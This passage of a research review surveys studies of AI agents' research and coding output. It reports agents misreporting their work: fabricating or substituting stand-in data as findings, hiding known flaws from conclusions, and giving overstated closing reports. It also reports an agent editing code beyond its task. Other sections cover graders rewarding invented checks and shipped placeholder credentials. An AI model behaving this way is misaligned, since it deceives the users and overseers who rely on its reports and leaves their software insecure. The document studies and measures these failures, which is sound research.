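Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each made up results in only 3 runs out of 100, while Qwen3.7-Max did so in 36. The much weaker GPT-5 mini did so in only 6, so capability doesn't fully explain the difference. All the models were about equally likely to test claims on synthetic output or take similar shortcuts. The 8 out of 10 in *MLR-Bench* covers both kinds of problem, while the 3% covers only made-up results, so the lower figure doesn't show that stand-in data has almost disappeared. The better agents rarely make up a result, but they still often get one by running real code on inputs they chose themselves.

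These rates may be too high because the judge's instructions called for 25 to 40 separate problems per run, and a program normally sent the analysis back if it contained too few. Human experts also labelled 50 runs and agreed with about 85% of the problems the judge identified in them. Fei and colleagues do not report agreement by type of problem.

#### An assumed baseline becomes a finding

In one run, MiniMax M3 had to combine the results of several trials that measured weight gain at different doses. The judge traced how an assumption ended up in the conclusions:

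1. The agent tried to read one trial's results online. The reply said that the numbers were in image tables that it could not read, and that it could not estimate them.
2. The agent estimated them anyway. A comment in its code says that it reconstructs the averages by "assuming a control baseline" of about 2,800 grams.
3. The code combined this baseline with fragments of the trial's description to produce an average for each group.
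4. It pooled these averages with figures from other trials, some of them real, and calculated standard effect sizes.
5. The agent reported a significantly negative effect at the 15% dose, with a p-value of 0.047.

A p-value indicates how surprising the data would be if there were no effect, so it is meaningful only if somebody measured the data. Here it made the guess look more certain than it had at the start. The agent partly disclosed this by marking the guess in the code and calling the step a reconstruction, but the conclusion about dose still depended on numbers that nobody had measured.

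Claude Sonnet 5 was more open in a study of whether farmers do better selling through private buyers or cooperatives. It simulated 400 farmers over 12 seasons, setting the reliability of payment to 0.72 for private buyers and 0.9 for cooperatives and giving private buyers much less stable contracts. In its own review, the agent disclosed that the authors had chosen these values and that the paper had not shown any difference between real buyers and real cooperatives. But it still delivered a paper whose main result, a gap between private buyers and cooperatives, followed directly from those assumptions.

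### Real numbers attached to the wrong result

A number from a real experiment can also fail to be evidence for the claim it appears in. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied this in papers from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine recent agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. A judge model gave only 21 of the 135 follow-ups a pass for research integrity.

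The judge rarely found overt cheating. Only 1% of its checks for hard-coded values failed, for example, but 52% of its checks on whether the paper matched the code failed, often over details. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs contained 320.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then sampled numbers from 18 papers and looked for each number in the agent's result files. The sample contained 211 numbers, excluding settings and extraction errors.

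| What the files contained | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The value, for the result that the paper described | 158 |
| The value, but only for something else | 47 |
| No source for the value | 6 |

Fifty-three numbers lacked support. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are misattributed. In one paper, a score reported for the proposed method belonged to the baseline. In another, the reported result of 0.1000 best matched a configuration setting. If that match is right, the agent chose the value before the experiment and then reported it as a measurement.

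But a match does not prove where the agent got a number. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly altered numbers from the papers and searched the files for them, they found 88% of the altered values. So a number the agent invented would usually match something too, and an annotator could label it as misattributed. For instance, one "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. The 81% may therefore include some invented numbers. The six numbers without a source are not clear evidence of invention either, since some came from earlier literature and others may come from calculations that the agent never saved.

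OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents passed on none. The judge was also GPT-6 Astra, which could have favored its own work. However, a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, graded a sample of 30 papers and also found the fewest problems in those by OpenAI's agents. A simple program that matched numbers to result files confirmed 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, although from only four papers, and between 8% and 17% for each of the seven agents from other developers. The program misses many valid numbers, so the unconfirmed ones are not necessarily wrong.

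Linking each number to the run that produced it would prevent many of these errors, but it would not have helped in the study of farmers, where every number came from a real run of the simulation.

### Why agents do not disclose stand-in data

An agent that reports stand-in data as a finding may have lost track of where the data came from, may have known and not said so, or may have been trained with rewards for output that looked complete. These explanations can overlap, since such training could be why an agent doesn't disclose what it knows. The same explanations are possible when a coding agent reports unfinished software as done.

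| Explanation | What the log should contain | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lost track | Early notes that call the data synthetic, then later notes that treat it as real | A reminder of the data's source just before the agent writes the report |
| The agent knew and did not say | A correct description of the data in its reasoning around the time it writes the report | A direct question about the source of each result |
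| Training rewarded complete-looking output | A substitute that appears when a required file or figure is missing | Training that gives full credit for an honest report of failure |

#### Losing track

Qiu and colleagues favor a version of this explanation. They suggest that agents become less likely to follow the ban on hard-coded output as a long task goes on. They did not test this, which they could have done by repeating the ban later in the run.

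*Into the Unknown* provides slight evidence against the idea that agents mainly forget things over time. If they did, an agent's longer runs should have scored lower for integrity than its shorter ones. Longer runs did score lower overall, but the link disappeared once Alfaqeeh and colleagues accounted for the agent and task in each run. However, the study measured hours rather than the amount of text in the context, and an agent can spend hours waiting for a calculation.

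Agents seem most likely to lose track of which values are provisional when work passes from one agent or model call to another. In *MLR-Bench*, Claude Code ran the experiments, and a separate model call wrote the paper from its results, figures and command log. If the results file did not label the data as simulated, the writing model could easily have taken it as real. Losing track would also explain misattributed numbers well, because an agent gains little by reporting a standard deviation as an average.

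#### Knowing and not saying

In many of the runs that Fei and colleagues studied, the agent clearly had the information it needed to qualify its results by the end. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 compared two chemical models and reported a difference of 2.0 in one and exactly 0.0 in the other. In its review, it explained that its setup guaranteed the zero, which made the contrast "partly circular". It still reported both figures in its conclusion without this caveat.

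This is only partial concealment, because the prompt required the agent to add its review to the end of the report. A careful reader would find the problem there, but someone who read only the conclusion would miss it. The instructions may also have contributed to the 82.5% in the table, because they required the agent to name the weakest point of its argument and hedge a weak conclusion, but did not explicitly require it to repair the report.

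Agents sometimes disclosed a stand-in only in the code. In a task on correcting errors in quantum computers, the agent had to search for the best of many possible settings. Its program returned a stored answer by default and ran the search only if someone turned on an option. A comment at the top of the program explained this, but a grader that looked only at the output would not have detected that the search never ran.

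Epoch AI's *InnovationEval* also provides evidence of awareness. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, agents in that study submitted the best of many nearly identical runs and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they knew about the practice.

An agent that admits fewer flaws does not necessarily do better work. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the least likely to identify a flaw and leave it in place, but left out serious limitations in 79 of 100 runs, more than any other model. Without a written admission, the logs cannot show whether the model overlooked these problems or chose not to mention them.

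#### Rewards for complete-looking output

Chen and colleagues suspect that Claude Code had learned to value complete-looking output. This fits their finding, shared by Qiu and colleagues, that stand-in data appeared after an experiment failed. But an agent could also use stand-in data because its prompt requires a finished product, whatever its training rewarded. The *MLR-Bench* prompt required scripts that ran without errors, figures with data points and tables comparing every method. It had no instructions for what to do if the experiment could not run.

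Graders can reward this kind of work. In another of Fei and colleagues' cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro assigned scores to about 20 features of two historical texts, then claimed to have checked them against a catalogue of 44 passages. The catalogue did not exist, but the model that graded the result gave it full marks. Opus 4.8's circular comparison also received full marks. If developers train agents with graders like these, the agents could learn that invented checks earn high marks. None of these studies was done with access to the models' training, so they cannot show that this happened.

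Changing the prompt would be an easy first test. Researchers could give an agent an experiment that is certain to fail and, in half of the runs, tell it that a clear account of the failure counts as a complete answer. In some runs, they could also remind the agent which data is synthetic just before it writes its report. If the reminder helped on its own, the agent had probably lost track of which data was synthetic. If the agent improved only when told it could report failure, it had probably known.

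## Repository studies: TODO comments, mocks and placeholder credentials

Many of the real software projects that agents work on are public, so researchers can search them for provisional values that an agent left in the code and that people then accepted or published. The researchers rarely have a record of the session in which the agent wrote the code, so they look for visible signs, such as a TODO comment, a name containing "mock" or a well-known dummy password.

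### TODO comments that agents write

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) covers 932,791 pull requests that agents opened on GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before it enters a shared repository. The agents were OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, in the versions available up to August 1, 2025. The paper's dataset includes the code changes for only 33,596 of the pull requests, which come from the more popular repositories.

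In *Characterizing Self-Admitted Technical Debt Generated by AI Coding Agents*, Brahmi, Ouni and colleagues (2026) took 525 comments from this dataset in which agents admitted technical debt and sorted them into 34 topics and 10 categories. Most of the comments concerned requirement or design debt. In the usual classification, requirement debt is unfinished functionality, and design debt includes temporary workarounds, so both can include provisional values.

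Agents and humans admitted many of the same problems in their comments, but the agents' comments were slightly more technical. Some categories appeared only in agents' comments, including build pipelines, dependencies and how to interpret the developer's prompt. Comments about interpreting the prompt seem closest to marked guesses, because they can show the next reader where the agent had to choose a meaning.

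Both groups often described a problem without saying clearly how to resolve it. The difference matters for a provisional value, as these two invented comments show:

```python
EUR_TO_USD = 1.10  # TODO: improve this

EUR_TO_USD = 1.10  # TODO: stand-in, call get_rate() once the key works
```

Both comments mark the rate as unfinished, but only the second would help an agent in a later session, because it explains why 1.10 is there and what should replace it.

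The exact rate of debt comments is unknown because the 525 comments may be only a sample. If they are all the debt comments in the 33,596 pull requests with code, there is about one for every 64 pull requests. Otherwise, the rate is higher.

Any such rate would also have to be compared with a human rate from the same projects, because rates can vary widely between projects. In *Is Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tested?*, Yoshimoto, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) found that 3.4% of the comments inside methods in eight open-source Java projects were admissions of technical debt, with the share ranging from 1.1% to 8.0% across projects.

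Their study also suggests that a TODO doesn't lead to much extra checking. Only 3.4% of the commits (saved sets of changes) that removed such a comment included a new test for the problem it described. In Hibernate, a database library, a developer removed a comment about a "wierd implementation" and rewrote the code beneath it without adding a test, and the rewrite introduced a bug. So the removal of a TODO doesn't show that anyone confirmed what replaced it.

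### TODO comments that people write about AI code

People also mark AI-written code as provisional. Al Mujahid and Imran searched public Python and JavaScript code for comments containing phrases such as "generated by ChatGPT". They found 6,540 distinct comments, of which 96 also contained TODO, FIXME, HACK or XXX. After they removed false matches, 81 of those 96 remained.

| How the comment describes the AI's part | Comments |
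|---|---|
| The AI wrote code that may work but still needs checking | 34 |
| The AI wrote code that is faulty, unfinished or redundant | 22 |
| The AI helped with an existing problem | 19 |
| Unclear | 6 |

One developer wrote that some Copilot code "works but doesn't mean it works all the time". Another kept a function from Copilot but admitted having "no clue what the regex is doing" (a regex is a pattern for matching text). Missing or postponed tests accounted for 21% of the comments, compared with about 2% in an older study of comments in general by Maldonado and colleagues. Al Mujahid and Imran conclude that developers often treat AI-generated code as "provisional material".

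These developers marked code as provisional because of who wrote it. In the shop example, a comment such as "TODO: Copilot wrote this, check it" at the top of `currency.py` would apply to both the user's 20% tax rate and the stand-in exchange rate. It would warn that nobody had checked the file, but it would not identify which value has to change. The agent was better placed to identify it, because it had the user's request in context when it wrote both lines.

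The 81 comments can't show how often people do this, because the search missed everyone who pasted in ChatGPT's code without saying so. Developers who record that ChatGPT wrote a function are unusually open. Much of the code also dates from 2023 and 2024, when developers mostly copied suggestions from an assistant instead of letting an agent work alone.

### When a mock is provisional

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, counted mocks in more than 1.2 million commits from 2025, drawn from 2,168 repositories that contained configuration files for a coding agent. They attributed 48,563 of the commits to agents because those commits named an agent as author or co-author.

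| Measure | Agents | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Commits that added or changed tests | 23% | 13% |
| Test commits that added mocks | 36% | 26% |
| The same, in the median repository with at least 50 agent commits | 36% | 28% |
| The same, in the median repository with 10 to 49 agent commits | 27% | 24% |

Agents added mocks more often overall, but the last two rows are a fairer comparison because they set agents against other authors in the same repositories. Hora and Robbes rate that difference as small where agents were most active and negligible where they were less active. Part of the overall gap therefore seems to come from the kind of project people use agents for.

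The "others" may also include some agents. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) mentions that Claude Code has an "undercover mode" that removes signs of AI authorship from commits. If many agent commits are counted among the "others", the true difference could be larger than the table shows.

None of this reveals how many mocks are provisional, because that depends on why the mock is there. The shop's pretend rate service could have any of these uses:

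| Use of the pretend service | Status |
|---|---|
| Tests use it so that they can run without the internet | Settled |
| Tests use it because nobody has connected the real service yet | Provisional until the connection exists |
| Tests use it, but the format of its replies is a guess | The mock can stay, but someone has to confirm the format |
| The shop itself uses it, so that a demo has prices to show | Provisional, and harmful if it ships |

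Hora and Robbes searched test files for names containing words such as "mock", "stub", "dummy" or "fake". This method treats the first three uses alike. It misses the last one because it ignores the shop's own code. In one of their examples, a test in the advertising library Prebid.js replaces a settings lookup so that the timeout is always 30. That number looks the same as the shop's guessed timeout, but it is settled because the test needs a known value.

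More mocks could mean that agents test parts of a program in isolation more often, which can make the tests less realistic. It doesn't follow that agents leave more unfinished work behind.

### Placeholder credentials and debug settings

Dummy passwords are easier to search for because models tend to reuse the same ones. For *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), the security company Invicti generated more than 20,000 web applications with different models. ("Vibe coding" means describing software to an AI and accepting the code with little review.) According to *Vibe coding security* (2026), the string "supersecretkey" appeared in 1,182 of these applications, or about 6%, and GPT-5 tended to use "supersecretjwt".

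These strings are more dangerous than the shop's dummy key, which the exchange-rate service will reject. The string "supersecretjwt" is a signing key. When a customer logs in, the application issues a token that identifies the customer and signs it with this key. Later it accepts any token with a valid signature. No outside party checks the key, so the dummy works in every test and after release, but an attacker who guesses it can sign a token that identifies them as an administrator.

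Invicti generated these applications for the study, and no user had prepared them for release. The 6% therefore measures how often models write this particular dummy value, which some users would replace before publishing. The figure also excludes made-up keys that look random.

Password scanners look for real secrets. Xie's VibeGuard, which checks a package just before publication, searches for the formats of real keys and skips obvious placeholders. This rule makes sense for preventing leaks, because a dummy key reveals no secret, but a scanner that follows it could miss a dummy signing key that leaves the application open to attackers. Xie notes that VibeGuard may also flag test fixtures that look like real keys, although those should stay.

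A debug setting that is correct during development can be wrong in the finished product. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic published a version of Claude Code that included a *source map*, a file that helps developers trace problems in a released program back to its original code. The file exposed about 512,000 lines of that code. Xie attributes the leak to a missing or incomplete list of files to exclude, made worse by a bug in Bun, the software that produced the file.

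This could happen without any error in the program's code. A developer who turns on source maps has no reason to write a TODO beside the setting, because source maps are the right choice during development. The lead developer of Claude Code had said that the tool wrote all of his contributions, but that does not show whether an agent or a person was responsible for the packaging rules.

Leftover debugging output can also leak credentials. The survey *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, November 2026) describes a study of add-ons for AI agents in which credentials leaked most often through debug logging.

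### Unfinished security in published applications

Jha and colleagues also cite *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026), an audit of 200 vibe-coded applications that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of them, along with "placeholder security logic". Elsewhere they write that "audits" have found security functions that are only placeholders, but they cite only this study.

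Deng and colleagues started with 9,041 public projects in which AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. All showed traces of Claude Code or Lovable, a website that builds applications from descriptions. They drew a random sample of 200 live web applications. Coding agents audited each one four times, and two of the researchers then confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities in 182 of the applications.

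The 91% therefore covers every kind of vulnerability, most of which were not placeholders. Two authors read the code, its history and the comments around it to find out how each vulnerability arose. Four of the eight causes they identified are relevant here.

| Cause | Vulnerabilities | Rated high or critical | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A task that the code marks as unfinished or temporary | 50 (4.2%) | 90% | A TODO in place of a password check |
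| A design meant for a demo | 174 (14.7%) | 79% | An encryption function that does not encrypt |
| A side effect of fixing an error | 100 (8.4%) | 77% | An extra login with a fixed password, added to get around a login error |
| A step left to the user | 72 (6.1%) | 67% | A default password that nobody changed |

In both examples, code that the agent had marked as provisional still shipped. The first is a login function that the agent wrote before the database had anywhere to store passwords. The agent left a comment to add the password check later and "For now, just log them in". When the application went live, anyone who knew a user's email address could log in as that user. The second is a function called `encrypt` that only rewrites text in base64, a format that anyone can reverse. Its comment reads "Base64, for demo".

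The most common cause, with 658 vulnerabilities, was a missing security rule that nobody had mentioned. If the agent had left out the password check without writing a comment, the authors would probably have counted it under this cause. The 50 therefore includes only marked tasks that shipped, and the number of temporary security shortcuts may be much higher.

A security function that does nothing can also look finished. One application called an encryption function that did not exist, and its error handling hid the failure, so the application kept storing secrets without effective encryption. Nothing in the code suggests that anyone planned to replace the call, and a search for stubs would not find it.

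#### Whether the agents forgot

Deng and colleagues attribute the 50 unfinished tasks to the limits of an agent's memory. They argue that as a project grows, a task drops out of the agent's context and nothing forces anyone to return to it. The repository data isn't enough to confirm this, but a follow-up experiment offers some evidence for it.

The researchers took 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the vulnerability appeared, and gave agents running GPT-5.6 models the same task. They repeated each setup three times and counted how often the vulnerability, or a similar one, came back.

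| Setup | Unfinished tasks (21 runs) | Demo designs (42 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt, mid-sized model | 6 | 13 |
| Stronger model | 6 | 10 |
| Prompt adds "review your changes" | 6 | 11 |
| Harness adds security instructions | 6 | 5 |
| Prompt adds "ready for production" | 3 | 5 |
| Detailed technical prompt | 11 | 23 |

Each run was a single task, so the agent had no long project over which to forget things, but it still left the same kind of gap in 6 of 21 runs with the short prompt. Forgetting may explain why some TODOs stay for months, but it can't be the only reason agents finish a task with a TODO in place.

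Telling the agent that the code had to be ready for production at least halved both kinds of failure. Asking it to review its changes barely helped. A likely reason is that the short prompt did not say what the program was for. A fake login is acceptable in a demo that only its developer will see but a serious problem in code on the public internet, so a value can be settled for one purpose and provisional for another. However, the 21 runs cover only seven vulnerabilities, so the drop from 6 to 3 could be chance.

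Across all the setups, the vulnerability came back in 434 of 1,680 runs. In 90 of those, the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment in place of a fix. In the other 344, the agent may have overlooked the risk or noticed it without mentioning it.

### How long problems stay in the code

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, measured how long problems remain after AI-written code enters a project. They examined 302,579 commits by Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin in 6,299 repositories. They used *static analysis*, which checks code for known bad patterns without running it. The method has three steps:

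1. **Compare.** Run the analysis on each file before and after the AI's commit.
2. **Attribute.** Count an issue as the AI's if it is new and lies on a line that the commit changed.
3. **Follow up.** Check whether the same issue is still in the latest version of the project.

Liu and colleagues found 484,366 new issues. Almost 90% were *code smells*, patterns such as unused variables that make code harder to maintain but may not cause a failure. They could follow 464,900 of the issues, and 22.7% of those were still there.

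| Age of the issue | Share still in the code |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 22.8% |

The share of issues that survive is about the same for the newest issues and the oldest. If developers kept clearing up old issues at a steady pace, it should fall with age. This suggests that people fix or delete most problems early and tend to leave the rest. But each row covers different commits, so changes in the tools or the projects could also produce this pattern. Two of the authors checked 99 issues by hand and found that the program had correctly identified whether the issue survived in about 85% of them.

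We can't read the 22.7% as a survival rate for provisional values, because static analysis doesn't record what the writer intended. In December 2024, for example, Devin wrote a web request with no timeout. The analysis flagged it, and the request is still in the project. An agent could satisfy the rule by adding any number, such as `RATE_TIMEOUT = 30` in the shop, although nobody knows whether 30 is right. A warning like this may therefore lead an agent to replace a visible gap with a guess that the analysis can't detect.

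In another of the study's examples, from the depth-camera library librealsense, Copilot replaced a number with the name `DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC` but never gave the name a value. The script failed when it reached that line, and a maintainer set the value to 3 about three weeks later. If Copilot had made up a value, the analysis would not have detected a problem.

Unmarked guesses could well last longer than the issues in this study, since developers have no tool that lists them. But developers may leave unused variables alone because they are harmless, and may fix a wrong exchange rate as soon as a customer complains. The study also left out tests and configuration files, and dummy keys are common in configuration files.

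### Counting values that nobody marked

Repository searches can only find provisional values that have some visible sign of being provisional. The table shows how the searches in this section apply to lines that an agent might leave in the shop.

| Line of code | Search that would find it |
|---|---|
| `EUR_TO_USD = 1.10  # TODO: use live rate` | TODO comments |
| `EUR_TO_USD = 1.10` | None |
| `RATE_TIMEOUT = 30` | None |
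| `FORCE_CURRENCY = "USD"` | None |
| `RATE_API_KEY = "abc123"` | Secrets, unless the scanner skips obvious placeholders |
| `TAX_RATE = 0.20  # TODO: adjust as needed` | TODO comments, although the value is settled |

Ignoring false alarms like the last one, the number of marks *M* that a search finds is

M = P × q

where *P* is the number of provisional values in the code and *q* is the share of them that the agent marked. The search measures *M*, but *P* and *q* are both unknown.

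A low count of TODO comments can mean that an agent finishes its work or that it doesn't mark its guesses. Suppose one agent leaves 10 provisional values in every 100 pull requests and marks 8 of them with TODO comments, while another leaves 80 and also marks 8. A search for TODO comments finds the same number for both, although the first agent has left 2 unmarked guesses and the second has left 72. If the second agent then started marking every provisional value, its count would rise from 8 to 80. It would appear ten times worse, even though only its comments had changed and its users were much better informed.

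To separate the two, researchers need to find unmarked values in some other way. Deng and colleagues had a similar problem, because their audit might have missed some vulnerabilities. They asked two outside researchers to audit 20 of the applications without seeing the results, and the two found nothing new. That check works because a reviewer can demonstrate a vulnerability by attacking the application. Reviewers have no similar test for whether the value in `RATE_TIMEOUT = 30` is provisional, so they need to know where the 30 came from.

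*AIDev* includes the agents' descriptions of their changes and 4,923 links to the reports or feature requests behind them, enough for at most about 15% of the pull requests with code. A researcher could sample the linked pull requests, list every new constant and check whether the request specifies it. If the request specifies a 30-second timeout, the value is settled. If neither the request nor the agent's description mentions a timeout, the agent may have guessed the value without saying so, or the user may have asked for it in a private conversation with the agent.

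## Records of real sessions: acting on TODO comments and reporting unfinished work

A public repository shows which provisional values stayed in the code, but not whether the agent noticed them or what it told the user. Session records provide some of that information because they include the files an agent opened, the commands it ran and its final report. Researchers can use them to check what an agent did after it read a TODO comment and whether its report matched its work.

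### What agents do when they read a TODO

Some TODO comments in Google's code include the number of a bug ticket. In the shop, such a comment might look like this:

```python
EUR_TO_USD = 1.10  # TODO(bug/123): use live rate
```

The ticket is the official record of whether anyone has dealt with the problem. In *Agent Distraction*, Saccone and Garikapati (2026) used ticket numbers to study agents automatically, across thousands of engineers and hundreds of millions of agent steps. When an agent read such a comment, the researchers checked whether it then acted on the bug, whether the developer had asked it to, and whether the ticket was still open.

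In 13% of the sessions in which an agent read files, it encountered a TODO or FIXME comment with a bug number. Agents ignored the comment in 94% of these encounters and took some action on the bug in the other 6%. In 83% of the sessions where an agent took action, nobody had asked it to.

Of these unprompted detours, 41% concerned tickets that were already closed: 32% where someone had fixed the bug, and 9% where the ticket was obsolete or the team had decided not to fix it. Another 57% concerned open tickets, and the remaining 2% concerned duplicate or restricted ones. When the ticket was open, the agent looked it up without editing code in 61% of cases and edited code in the other 39%.

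The table applies these rates to 10,000 sessions in which an agent reads files.

| What happened | Rate | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read a TODO or FIXME with a bug number | 13% | 1,300 |
| It acted on that bug | 6% of 1,300 | 78 |
| Nobody had asked it to | 83% of 78 | 65 |
| The ticket was already closed | 41% of 65 | 27 |
| The ticket was open and the agent edited code | 39% of 57% of 65 | 14 |

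Saccone and Garikapati give the 6% as a share of encounters, but the table treats each of the 1,300 sessions as one encounter. An agent has several chances to act in a session with several TODOs, so the true number could be higher than 78.

In one session, an agent investigating one bug opened a test file, found a TODO about another, and spent several steps researching its ticket, although that second bug had been fixed since 2023. In another session, an agent found a TODO about a bug during an investigation, searched Google's code and internal documents for that bug, and changed some code that downloads models. When the developer objected, the agent admitted that it had gone beyond the task. Saccone and Garikapati describe both detours as trivial to minor.

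#### What the detours cost

To estimate the cost of an unprompted detour, they used a regression, which compares sessions with and without one while holding other differences constant. It controlled for:

- the developer
- the complexity of the codebase
- the type of task
- the model tier
- the number of files the agent read
- the length of the first prompt
- the step at which the bug reference appeared

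The calculation also accounted for the tendency of sessions by the same developer to be similar. Sessions with a detour had 70% more steps, used 77% more tokens and kept the developer waiting 105% longer.

These increases are large, but they affect only 65 of the 10,000 sessions. If those 65 would otherwise have been average, the detours add about 0.5% to the steps and tokens of all 10,000 sessions and 0.7% to the waiting time. The detours may not have caused all of the difference, because a session that is already long gives the agent more opportunities to wander off. The controls reduce this problem but probably don't remove it.

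#### What ignoring a TODO means

The published figures do not separate TODOs that mattered to the task from those that didn't, so the 94% does not show that agents fail to track provisional values. An agent that comes across the TODO about the exchange rate while adding a page footer should leave the rate alone. If the user has complained that dollar prices are wrong, the same comment points to the cause and the agent should act on it.

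These traces also provide little evidence about how agents treat their own placeholders. A comment with a ticket number was usually there before the session began, so the agent had to judge somebody else's note. The traces could probably show whether an agent returns to a TODO it wrote an hour earlier, if someone compared the author of each comment with the agent reading it.

### Comments that outlive their tickets

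When a TODO says that a value is temporary and its ticket says that the work is done, an agent cannot tell from the comment alone which one to believe. Suppose bug 123 is closed but the shop still contains the line with 1.10. Any of these could have happened:

- **Someone connected the live rates and nothing uses 1.10 any more.** Both the value and the comment can go.
- **Someone connected the live rates in the shop's mobile app and closed the ticket too early.** On the website, 1.10 is still provisional, and the comment is the only sign of it.
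- **The shop agreed on a fixed rate of 1.10 with its bank, so the team closed the ticket as "won't fix".** The value is now settled and the comment is misleading.

Google built agents to clean up such comments across its code. The agents first looked for references to bugs that the tracker listed as fixed or obsolete. Saccone and Garikapati found that this was not enough to tell whether a comment still mattered, so the agents also checked the history of the ticket, the file and the surrounding code, sometimes going back several years. An agent proposed a deletion only if it could confirm that the comment's purpose was also obsolete. Over six months, the agents removed thousands of comments, and human reviewers accepted more than 95% of the proposed deletions.

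So agents seem able to work out the status of old code when that is their whole task and they have the necessary records. The acceptance rate doesn't show how many obsolete comments they missed, or how closely the reviewers checked each history. Wrongly deleting a comment would also be worse than most mistakes of this size. In the second case above, it would leave the stand-in rate in the code looking like a settled value.

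The cleanup addresses the same problem that outdated instruction files cause. It also makes the remaining comments more useful, because an agent that follows a TODO is less likely to end up at a closed ticket.

### How often agents misreport their work

Most users don't read every line an agent changes, so they rely on its closing report to learn what is unfinished. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined how often developers had to correct such reports, using 20,574 sessions recorded between September 2024 and April 2026 in 1,639 public repositories. The agents included Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex.

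Tang and colleagues counted a problem only if the developer objected to something or corrected it in the conversation. GPT-5.4 read each session and listed 29,896 of these episodes, and a second pass removed those the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and agreed that 93% were real.

In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early. In more than a quarter of those, it also broke an explicit instruction. Some agents kept marking tasks as done although the developer had told them to wait for approval.

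In 26.95% of all episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those, it had made a plausible guess about something the developer left unspecified. Agents also settled too quickly on one explanation of a technical problem and acted as if they had confirmed it.

Agents rarely corrected themselves. Only 1,504 episodes of any kind had a visible resolution. The agent fixed the problem without a complaint from the developer in about 45 of these (3%), and only after the developer pushed back in more than 90%.

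#### Whether it is getting worse

Misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. But the number of episodes per user message fell over the same period, so agents may not be misreporting more often. Faulty code became a smaller share of the total, which would raise the share of everything else.

The growth could also reflect a shift toward command-line sessions, which became more common later in the study. Misreporting accounted for 26.66% of episodes in those sessions and 20.36% in code editors. When Tang and colleagues looked at the two settings separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

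Only 4.30% of all episodes were attributed to lost context, such as an agent reverting to a design the developer had already rejected. This is some evidence that forgetting is not the main problem. However, the cause labels matched the experts' labels only 72% of the time, and in almost half of the misreporting episodes the cause could not be determined from the log.

### False claims in closing reports

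Developers can object only to the false claims they notice. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, published in November 2026, also looks for the ones they miss. Its two parts both use the SWE-chat collection that Tang and colleagues used.

The first part sorts false claims by type. The researchers started from 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' misreporting episodes and kept those in which the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem or corrected the claim. They checked each claim against the session's records, because an agent's admission could also be wrong. They could classify 339 claims, of which 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. The table shows the three ways they did so, with invented examples from the shop.

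| Type of claim | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated completeness: a required part is missing | 110 (32.4%) | "All prices now use live rates", when invoices still use 1.10 |
| Overstated handling of conditions: the code fails in a case the claim covers | 71 (20.9%) | "Conversion works for every currency", when Swiss francs cause an error |
| A partial result as proof of a larger one | 56 (16.5%) | "The rate service works", after a test with a mock |

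The remaining claims misstated what the agent had seen or done, credited work to the wrong place, or gave a faulty technical explanation.

Overstated completeness is the type closest to a forgotten placeholder, but most of the researchers' examples don't involve a provisional value. In one, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository and the user's pull request had not changed. In a closer example, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again and see everything. The new default had no effect because the agent had missed a second copy of the limit in the web page, which still requested 100 results each time.

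#### How common they are

For the second part, the researchers randomly drew 500 sessions they had not already used and took one report from each where they could. Of the 435 reports about actual work, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 57 contained three or more. One researcher labelled the claims and another verified the labels.

This suggests that users let many false claims pass. Tang and colleagues' figures give about 3,600 misreporting episodes in 20,574 sessions, so at most 18% of their sessions had one. That is half the rate found here in single reports, even though a session can contain many reports. The comparison is rough because the two collections have different mixes of agents.

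When a user did challenge a claim, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and a median of five and a half minutes of work by the agent. That isn't much for any one claim, but the user first has to notice that something is wrong.

A model can catch many of these claims before the user sees them. The researchers wrote a checking procedure based on their list of types and ran it with GPT-6 Astra, giving the model each report and the record of the work that led up to it. The model found 87% of the false claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false. When they only asked the same model whether the report contained unfaithful claims, it found 60% of the false claims.

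#### What a true report can leave out

A check of this kind works on what a report claims. Suppose the agent finishes the shop with the stand-in rate still in place and writes one of these reports:

| Report | True? | Does the user learn about 1.10? |
|---|---|---|
| "Currency conversion is finished and uses live rates." | No | No |
| "I added currency conversion and a test, which passes." | Yes | No |
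| "I added currency conversion. The dollar rate is still a stand-in." | Yes | Yes |

Only the first report would count toward the 37%, although the second leaves the user just as unaware of the problem. A report that left out the guessed timeout wouldn't count either if it made no false claims. The 37% therefore covers only false assurance and doesn't measure how many reports leave out a provisional value.

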